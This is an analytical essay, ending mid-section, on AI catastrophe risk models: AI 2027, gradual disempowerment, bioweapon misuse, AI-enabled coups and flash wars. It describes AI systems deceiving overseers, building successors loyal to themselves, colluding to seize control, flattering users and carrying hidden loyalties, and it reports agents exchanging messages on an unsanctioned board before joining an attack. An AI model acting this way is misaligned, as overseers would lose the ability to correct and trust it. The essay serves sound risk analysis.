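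In a paper summarized by GovAI, AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others consider what would happen if AI did all AI research. They argue that automation could add the equivalent of millions of people to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, 董's account of the paper, reports that historical data from three areas of AI research suggest that a 1% increase in research effort produces an improvement of about 1.2% to 1.9%. If that held after full automation, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, and what now takes developers a year would take about five weeks.

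The two papers disagree less than their headline numbers make it seem. When AI research is fully automated, research effort grows along with the AI systems that supply it, so the feedback is much stronger than when people do most of the work. A feedback loop that fades now could therefore accelerate once research is fully automated. Still, Hinton and his co-authors describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect, and they don't claim that an explosion has begun or is inevitable. Pachocki sounds more certain. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that he expects AI to improve itself without human intervention soon.

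### AI 2027 as a worked scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, presents this risk model as a month-by-month story. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI. The authors thought these events could plausibly happen in 2027, though most expected them to take somewhat longer.

A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models early in 2027, which makes the American government less willing to slow down. By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a model that writes code better than any human. Even so, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is only about four times faster than it would be without AI, because extra programmers don't help much when there aren't enough chips for their experiments.

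Agent-3 helps build Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and has goals of its own. Its overseers can no longer follow most of its work. They find signs that it has deceived them and may be planning to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. In October 2027 someone leaks this to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

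The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears that China will catch up. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, charms the public and the government, and gains more and more authority. The successor makes a secret bargain with China's leading AI. Robots take over the economy, and in 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and rebuilds from an older model whose reasoning people can read. Humans survive, but a very small group holds enormous power.

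The takeover is slower than in Yudkowsky's example, and most of it looks like success. Governments racing each other hand Agent-4 what it needs, so it never has to defeat an army. The speed of the research matters mainly because it produces a system that its makers can't check, at a time when they feel unable to wait. This scenario is more believable than one in which an AI wins from a laboratory in an afternoon, but it also gives people a couple of years after the leak to change course.

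In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that the quantities they had forecast, such as benchmark scores, were advancing at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were about on track. If everything continued at 65% of the pace, the leak would come in early 2029 instead of October 2027. That is a good result for such specific forecasts, although the authors were marking their own work. It also tests only the opening of the story, where they were mostly extending existing trends. Nothing that happened in 2025 could show whether a system like Agent-4 would turn against its makers, or whether a committee would let it carry on. (The authors have since discussed their differences with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a more ordinary technology.)

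### Many systems without a fast takeoff

People could also lose control suddenly after years of fairly steady progress. Suppose banks, armies and power companies all come to rely on AI agents from several developers, and the agents share a flaw because their developers used similar training methods. Each agent would like more power but behaves well, because people would shut it down if it acted alone. Then a war or a large cyberattack makes people less able to respond. Some agents stop cooperating with people, which improves the other agents' chances of success, and within days most have joined in.

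In this scenario, no single system has a decisive strategic advantage, just as no single human rules over the chimpanzees. Carlsmith considers our position "tenuous" if nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and drive most scientific and economic growth. This situation could arise after a slow takeoff as well as a fast one.

This model requires the agents to act together, or at least at the same time. There is now some evidence that they can. METR's August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. But METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how their test was scored, and they all came from one company and were working on similar tasks. Agents with different goals and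 owners would have more reasons to distrust each other, and one might do better by reporting the others' plans in return for more resources.

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, long expected a relatively gradual takeoff that people could make safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind shows that worry about a sudden loss of control is no longer confined to people who always expected an intelligence explosion, though it isn't evidence of any particular mechanism.

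### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that we shouldn't expect self-improvement to keep accelerating, because good ideas get harder to find. His evidence includes a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the regular doubling of computer-chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in what computers can do. An intelligence explosion would have to overcome these problems for a long time, and he thinks those who predict one have given too little evidence that it would.

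He is right that the burden of proof is on them. But the chip figures don't show that feedback would fade. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, so each doubling of research effort produced nearly five doublings of density. If denser chips had supplied proportionally more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. But chips couldn't do that research, so the industry had to keep hiring people. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI can replace every input to AI research or only some.

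Computing power is the most obvious thing that AI research labor can't replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. A million AIs doing research would need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Some algorithmic improvements also work well only in very large models, so they may be of little use until developers have enough computing power to train one.

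Progress can also stall because AI helps with only part of a job. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost can't fall below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows because AI can't yet improve the remaining steps.

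Supporters of the model reply that AI researchers might find ways to learn more from each experiment. Companies that earn more from better AI can also buy more chips, which strengthens the feedback, although factories and data centers take time to build. Even a temporary spurt could be dangerous, because a lead that grew for only a year could be decisive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow areas where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as mathematics and software. A system that improved only in those areas might remain a poor negotiator or military planner, which would make a takeover harder. But it may not rule one out, because hacking is also software work that is easy to check, and the system might be able to break into almost any computer long before it could run a country.

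The physical world would still slow down a very capable AI. Vaccines and weapons need testing, and a robot factory takes months or years to build, however clever its designer is. These delays are good evidence against scenarios in which an AI goes from a laboratory to world domination in a few days. They are weaker evidence against scenarios like *AI 2027*, in which people build the factories because they believe the AI is on their side.

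## Risk models in which control is lost gradually

People could also lose control of the future without any AI system seizing it. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor can together do irreversible damage.

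### How smaller harms could lead to collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect each other. A small disturbance, such as a trading error or a failed power station, spreads to other parts and can grow as it does. Past a threshold, even a moderate shock can change the whole system abruptly, as glass under increasing pressure suddenly shatters.

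Her argument depends on the harms making each other worse. Suppose, in an invented example, that a society can survive any shock smaller than 100, and that five kinds of AI harm each lower that limit by 10, together bringing it to 50. But fake videos do more damage when people already distrust the government, and other pairs of harms may interact similarly. If each of the ten possible pairs lowers the limit by another 3, it falls to 20. A shock of 30 would then destroy the society, which would have survived if the harms had only added up.

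Kasirzadeh's own scenario takes place in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after its five groups of harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then, deepfakes and persuasive AI assistants have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, and private labs with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The collapse then goes as follows:

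1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which AI manipulation had already made unstable, crash.
3. Riots break out, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order.
4. Errors in AI systems that used to be minor get worse in the chaos and disrupt healthcare and communications.
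5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario explains quite well how an attack could do far more damage in a weakened world than in a healthy one, but it is less convincing about why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. But Covid-19 shows only that a shock can spread everywhere, and the world largely recovered. The scenario probably needs something more, such as a pathogen that kills nearly everyone, to rule out survivors rebuilding over several centuries.

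Writers also disagree about whether a gradual decline counts as a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be a single decisive event, so Ord might not count a long decline as one. Greaves prefers an expected-value definition, under which a decline at any speed counts if it destroys enough of the value of humanity's future.

### Christiano's two-part account

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes a world that keeps functioning while people lose their influence over it. He thinks AI catastrophe probably won't look like a malicious system taking its creators by surprise, unless takeoff is very fast.

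In the first part of his account, machine learning makes us much better at tasks whose results we can measure quickly than at other tasks. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because nobody can check the result next week and adjust. Police forces might then reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. Investors might try to use their wealth to change the world, but their advisers would only make them believe they were succeeding.

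In this scenario, a whole society makes the boat-racing agent's mistake. For a while people notice the problems and choose better measures. But eventually the systems become too complicated for people to fix on their own, so they hand the repairs to AI systems that are also pursuing something easy to measure. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

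The second part concerns systems that seek influence and do well in training because that helps them gain it, as in deceptive alignment. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He thinks developers might instill the right goals before systems are sophisticated enough to use this strategy.

These systems would mostly gain influence by being useful. Some would fail visibly, perhaps when an automated company took money and disappeared, but if people caught every small failure, there might never be a medium-sized one to warn them. Once society depended too heavily on automation to recover if many systems failed together, a war or natural disaster could lead the systems to stop cooperating all at once. People could also lose control without a visible disaster, if military leaders gave an order one day and nothing happened.

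Only this second part requires agents that seek power, though the first still requires misalignment in a broad sense, because the systems pursue metrics that differ from what people wanted. Christiano says we would face both problems if we failed to solve intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that solving this problem wouldn't be enough. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people control them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thinking. If AI replaces that work and thinking, the need weakens, and those controls may weaken with it.

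Companies that no longer need workers have less reason to pay or listen to them. Culture changes because AI produces more of what people read and watch. Until now, an ideology that made its followers unable to feed themselves has tended to disappear with them. Once AI does the work, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. A state that gets its income from taxing AI has less reason to care what its citizens want.

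States that live on oil offer some precedent for the last claim. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to help people. It also claims that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments share a good deal of the oil money with their citizens but give them little political power. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil and kept it afterwards. These cases suggest that people could lose political power without becoming destitute, and that good institutions might prevent even that loss of power.

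Pressure in one of these domains can defeat resistance in another. Suppose voters want people to keep making the important decisions in banks. A bank that agrees will lose customers to a rival whose AI decides faster, so the voters ask for a law that binds every bank. But the government depends on taxes from the AI-run banks and fears that they will move abroad. The voters try to build a larger movement, but AI systems produce most of the news, and the banks can pay for as much of it as they like. Nobody has to plan this outcome. Each effort fails because it needs support from a domain where people have already lost influence.

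### What the accounts assume

The accounts differ in what they require of the AI systems and in when the loss becomes permanent.

| Account | Does any AI have to seek power or intend harm? | Would aligned systems prevent it? | When does the loss become irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | No, though people use AI to do harm | Not reliably, because misuse and job losses would remain | When a shock hits a society too weak to recover |
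| Christiano, measurement | No | Probably, if they pursued what people want instead of a proxy | At no clear moment, as human reasoning loses its ability to correct the system |
| Christiano, influence-seeking | Yes, some must seek influence | Yes | When society could no longer recover from many systems failing together |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | They say no, but critics disagree | When people can no longer regain the influence they have lost |

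Intent alignment helps little in Kasirzadeh's scenario because a perfectly obedient system might obey a criminal. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a more ordinary problem, in which a company's AI might serve it faithfully while competition pushes every company toward a result all their owners would dislike.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing it permanently. It represents human agency as a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low number describes only the present, and disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. This separates disempowerment from ordinary delegation, such as hiring an accountant, where a person gives up many decisions but can still fire the accountant.

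Christiano thinks people will eventually be unable to stop using the AI systems that work for them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. In his view, we could therefore lose control well before anyone tries to take it back.

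### Whether owners and voters would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay from August 2025, questions why humans would lose economic power. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among huge numbers of them might keep those wages low, and governments could tax whatever they did earn. People would also remain the main customers for culture, so they would still influence what AI produced.

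The essay accepts that this could leave most people with very little power, but doubts that the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would lose theirs too. They would have truthful AI advisers if alignment had succeeded, and they would be few enough to make a deal. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

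This is a good objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose control, but it is less reassuring about existential risk, because Carlsmith's premise requires only that nearly all of them do. If ten thousand people owned the whole economy and everyone else permanently depended on their goodwill, humanity would arguably be disempowered even though humans still ran everything. This could happen without a coup if the owners let competition take its course.

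Widespread job loss to AI wouldn't necessarily leave most people starving. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which widespread use of AI displaces workers until they can't afford what they need to survive. But if AI made the economy ten times larger, 5% of its output would equal half of everything we produce today. Most people would become that poor only if the owners and their governments refused to share even a small fraction, and the oil states suggest that some would share much more.

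People could also keep their voting rights and shares after these stopped giving them control. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely more and more on AI to advise them, write laws and even tell them what the law is. A minister who can't understand a policy or find anyone independent to check it has formal authority but little influence. The essay replies that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an excellent idea, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. That may be true, but the minister would still want to be able to check the advice and reverse the decision, as an accountant's client can.

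### Whether aligned AI would warn people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss of control is unlikely unless AI is misaligned, because aligned AI would give people honest and very capable advisers. People could ask them whether their choices were leading to disaster and what to do about it. The paper also expresses doubt that mild misalignment would last for years while millions of AI systems worked on fixing it. The systems might succeed, or they might sabotage the work, in which case the risk is power-seeking AI. The paper allows for a third possibility, that the systems collect their rewards without caring whether the problem gets solved.

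A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claims that corrigibility would solve gradual disempowerment. Roughly, a corrigible AI lets people correct and redirect it, although the commenter has a particular version in mind. Corrigibility would help an owner who wanted to change course, but it might not help a company that wanted to slow down while its competitors didn't.

People may also prefer not to hear the warning. The essay was an attempt to build the best case for the other side, and that case turned out to be more convincing than expected. In its scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and customers like assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Some people still choose truthful AI, but others take their warnings as an attack on their status. Those who care most about the danger also start fewer AI businesses,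 so their share of the world's resources keeps shrinking. Humanity loses control even though each assistant tells its user what the user wants to hear.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, used automated analysis to study whether 1.5 million conversations with Claude had the potential to distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their values. In some conversations, the AI confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

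Among conversations on which users gave feedback, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of users who gave feedback may have changed. Users also gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which is more worrying for the argument about honest advisers. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

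This is far from humanity losing control. The study measured the *potential* for harm to individuals, mostly without seeing what they did next, and people can follow bad advice about a relationship without losing any political influence. Two of its authors also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper, and others work at Anthropic. The researchers suggest an indirect connection. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but their work reflects people's values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people care about even before AI works independently.

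### Whether people would have time to respond

A slow disaster should be easier to stop than a fast one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives this as a reason to put off work on the problem, because we'll understand it better once it begins and will have more capable AI to help. If nearly everyone is losing power, they will also have a strong reason to do something about it.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, thinks gradual models leave out this kind of response. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and describe societies sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, people organize, change their minds and fight over new technologies. He borrows the historian Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

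In the invented example of a society whose limit had fallen to 20, if resistance from frightened voters forced reforms that raised the limit to 35, the society would survive a shock of 30. But the criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, because much of their argument is about why resistance might fail. Christiano also expects populist movements for reform, though he thinks they will be badly directed.

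Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumor can cause a run on a healthy bank. The upheaval might stop a dangerous trend, or it might start a serious conflict that makes cooperation harder.

The warning period could also be shorter than "gradual" suggests. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which AI improves smoothly but human jobs can disappear slowly or all at once. If firms work best with a mix of people and machines, the human share falls continuously. If they work best with only people or only machines, human firms can survive until AI firms become cheaper, and then disappear together.

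For example, suppose a human firm charges $100 for a service, an AI firm charges $145 for the same service, and the AI firm's price falls by $10 a year. The human firm keeps all its customers for four years and loses them in the fifth. Someone who watched only employment figures would see no problem until then, although anyone who compared the prices could have predicted the loss. Real customers don't all switch at once, so the change would probably be less abrupt, but even if AI improves steadily, employment may not fall steadily enough to serve as a warning.

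### Whether anyone could test these models

Christiano's story is particularly hard to test before it is too late. Rising incomes don't count against it, because he expects people to become richer at first, and it is consistent with both political unrest and calm. If almost anything that happens in the next twenty years would fit the story, we can't learn much from those years about whether it is true.

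Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that her model is too complex to be useful for predicting anything. She regards the complexity as an advantage because it shows what to monitor, including how harms interact and how close society is to a threshold. But she also lists how to identify early warning signals as an open question. Until someone can estimate roughly where a threshold is, it will always be possible to claim that a society that hasn't collapsed is just short of it.

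*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within military AI. One difficulty is distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, a problem that Kulveit and colleagues list among their research priorities. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. That person has lost a skill but can still go where they want.

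The models could yield predictions that are easier to prove wrong. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that get more of their revenue from AI and less from wages should become less responsive to ordinary voters, even after allowing for differences in wealth and earlier political institutions. Companies that automate their management should start making choices that their shareholders would reject if they understood them. If neither happened after AI had replaced a large share of human work, that would be fairly strong evidence against gradual disempowerment. It would be much weaker evidence against Christiano's scenario, because influence-seeking systems would have good reason to behave well until they no longer needed us.

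## Risk models in which people use AI to cause the catastrophe

People could also bring about a catastrophe with AI that does exactly what they want. A terrorist might use it to make a weapon, a general might use it to take over a country, or two states might give it control of their missiles because neither trusts the other. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers of AI by their source:

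- Malicious use, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do harm.
- AI race, in which competition pushes states or companies to deploy unsafe AI, even though this is in nobody's interest.
- Organizational risks, in which badly run developers cause accidents or let thieves copy a model.
- Rogue AI, in which a system pursues goals of its own and people can't control it.

Carlsmith's six premises deal only with rogue AI. Attacks and coups count as malicious use, and war falls mainly under the AI race. But one source of risk can make another worse. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a company trying to keep up with its rivals spends less on security, its model leaks, and people with malicious aims get a system they couldn't have built.

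### Attacks meant to kill on a large scale

In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the cult wanted to end the world but fell far short because it lacked the ability. They worry that AI could give a similar group the expert help it needs. Pathogens concern them most, because an infection keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they think AI assistants could increase that number by orders of magnitude.

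Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

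So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped a good deal or slightly hindered people.

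Even the top of that range is far below an orders-of-magnitude increase, which is fairly good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 couldn't turn large numbers of novices into capable virologists. It is weaker evidence about newer models or more skilled users, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But a real attacker would also face obstacles that the participants didn't, such as equipping a laboratory and obtaining materials.

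Much of the reassurance about biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily get from instructions. Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) argues that safety assessments based on this idea may create a false sense of security. It discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The trial gives this argument some support, because growing cells was supposed to require tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the internet group managed it. But most participants got stuck at later stages, so skill still seems to be a barrier.

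Developers have also reported on how much their models could help. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, said the company couldn't rule out that the model could contribute meaningfully to such weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic now distinguishes help with known chemical or biological weapons from help with new ones. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the threshold for known weapons but not for new ones, and it put protections in place for both.

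Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says the question was whether the model could replace the extremely specialized expertise that a well-resourced team would need. The review also points out that the company depends on labor-intensive evaluations. If such tests are slow and hard to interpret, a company may keep concluding that its models are below a threshold for some time after they have reached it. Adding the safeguards anyway is a sensible response to that uncertainty.

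### Coups that need fewer people

One such safeguard is to limit who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes releasing one model in two forms, and the one for general use won't do certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. This makes it harder for a terrorist to misuse the model. But if governments went much further and let only a trusted few use powerful AI, those few might misuse it themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "top-down" misuse and warn that it could entrench a totalitarian regime.

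Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, explain why AI would make it easier to seize power. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow illegal orders, officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. If AI can do their jobs, whoever controls the AI no longer needs their cooperation.

Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each independently has a 90% chance of cooperating (these numbers are invented). The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12%. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the other five cooperate is about 59%.

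"AI-Enabled Coups" describes several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person. The leader of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few insiders could keep the best models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop them. Secret loyalty resembles deceptive alignment, except that a person put the hidden aim there.

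Today's AI can't replace an army, and plotters would still have to deal with courts, voters and other people's AI systems, so the argument mostly concerns governments that have already automated much of their work. AI that could reliably do the ordinary jobs of soldiers and officials might be enough, even if it weren't superintelligent. Companies have plenty of reasons to build AI that can do most jobs.

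Replacing people with AI could also keep a regime in power. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a regime could use AI to watch a whole population without needing millions of willing informers and officials. Dictatorships have often fallen when a ruler died, but AI could keep such a regime running after its ruler's death.

### Wars that nobody wants

A war fought with AI could become catastrophic even if everyone involved is trying to prevent that. Suppose one country lets AI decide how to respond to a missile attack because people are too slow. Its rival now has less time to react, so it does the same. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a "flash war", in which a false alarm sets off automatic attacks and counterattacks before anyone can intervene. They compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to each other and a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared in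 minutes. Cities destroyed in a flash war would not recover as quickly as the market did.

People have kept false alarms from escalating before. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be false and ignored it. A machine that followed the protocol could have started a nuclear war.

Leaders may also accept the danger knowingly. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who think automating their weapons would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe or even extinction, while refusing would bring a 99% chance of losing a war. If they consider defeat almost as bad as extinction, automating seems rational. But their rivals can reason the same way. If both sides automate and each adds an independent 10% risk of extinction, the total risk is 19% and neither side has gained an advantage.

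Researchers at the think tank RAND considered several ways AI could lead to a major war and concluded that it was unlikely to trigger one directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and institutions and human oversight add protection. This is a good argument as long as people make the decisions. But an arms race could remove much of that human oversight, and deterrence does little to prevent accidents.

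*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state's own behavior affects how likely its adversary is to race, so "they will do it anyway" isn't a complete defense of racing.

### What would make these catastrophes existential

A pandemic, coup or war could kill millions of people without destroying humanity's long-term potential. In an essay for Scientific American, a RAND scientist says his team examined whether AI could use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill every human, leaving aside whether it would want to. They found that killing everyone would be very hard, but they didn't rule it out.

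But a collapse without recovery or a permanent world dictatorship would also count as existential. Of the three kinds of disaster, a seizure of power seems the most likely to become existential, because the people who seized power would try to keep it. They would still have to control the whole world rather than one country, and keep control more or less forever.

These disasters could also lead to an AI takeover. A comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup will probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotters have to trust the AI to take control, and they can't easily use people to keep it in check.

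### Why solving alignment isn't enough

An intent-aligned AI does what its user wants, so it would reliably assist a terrorist or serve as a dictator's army. *Against racing to AGI* treats the misuse of aligned AI as a separate catastrophic risk, and adds that even if people prevented such a catastrophe for years, it could still happen later, once the technology or the people in charge had changed. For illustration, a 1% chance every year would add up to about a 63% chance over a century.

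Developers could train AI to obey both the law and its operator. A model that refused to help with mass murder or a coup would restore some of the protection that comes from soldiers and officials who can say no. But an insider or someone who stole the model might be able to train the refusals away. A system that refuses orders more readily might also refuse to let its developers correct it, so they depend more on having given it good values. Preventing misuse is therefore in some tension with keeping control of a misaligned system, although a model could refuse to carry out a massacre and still let people switch it off.

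### The Argument from Human Frailty

Some critics think that if people are the real danger, we needn't spend much time worrying about AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. "Frailty" covers our limited knowledge and judgment as well as vices such as selfishness and recklessness, and organizations can have it too. Slightly shortened, the argument goes:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if there is human frailty.
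2. If so, we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, we can reduce the risk in this way.
4. We have other good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios involving AGI, superintelligence or AI takeover.
6. Therefore, there is little need to do so.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. Several groups of researchers might each act reasonably while their combined discoveries created a danger that none of them foresaw. A defender could count this lack of foresight as a frailty too, but then almost any technological disaster would come from human frailty, and the premise would be true without telling us anything about AI.

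They also reject premise 5, because we may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which frailties matter. Suppose a company releases a dangerous system because its staff can't tell that the system is deceiving them. Their ignorance could be called a human frailty, but fixing it would take research on detecting deception, which is the kind of work the argument considers unnecessary. Some frailties may also be impossible to overcome in time. Swoboda and colleagues note that eminent experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much about AI risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

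More careful companies and better regulators would indeed reduce many risks at once, but the argument gives us no reason to think that advanced systems will have safe goals. Human misuse mostly adds to the risk from misalignment. If someone accepted Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, which excludes misuse, and added a separate 3% chance (again an invented figure) of an existential catastrophe from misuse, coups or war, their total would be nearly 8%.

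### How the risk models compare

The models call for different defenses, so preparing for only one of them could leave people exposed to the others.

| Risk model | Speed | Who acts | Is misalignment required? | Likely warning signs | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control | Days or months at the end, perhaps after years of build-up | One AI system or many | Yes | Deception in tests, escapes and unauthorized cooperation between systems, though capable systems may hide these | Alignment, monitoring and the ability to stop in time |
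| Gradual loss of control | Years or decades | People and institutions that hand decisions to AI | Disputed | Governments that need voters less, and decisions that nobody can check | Laws and agreements that preserve human influence |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Weeks or months once an attack begins | Terrorists, other small groups or states | No | Foiled plots, and tests showing that AI gives attackers substantial help | Limits on access, early detection of outbreaks and protective equipment |
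| Seizure of power | Days for a coup, or years for a slower takeover | Political, military or company leaders | No | AI that answers to one person, and secret access to the best models | Audits for hidden loyalties, shared access and AI that refuses illegal orders |
| War between states | Minutes for a flash war, after years of racing | Governments and armed forces | No | Less human control over weapons, and automated responses to false alarms | Human control of nuclear weapons and agreements between rivals |

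## How the form of the argument changes the estimate

When someone combines their judgments about each part of the story into one estimate, the result can depend on how they divide up the story. This is because people are bad at judging events that depend on each other, and any list of steps leaves some futures out. The division shouldn't affect the estimate, since the probabilities of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100% either way.

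### The multiple-stage objection

Suppose an argument has six premises, and someone finds each of them quite likely if the earlier ones are true. If they give each premise 80%, the conclusion gets only 26%:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

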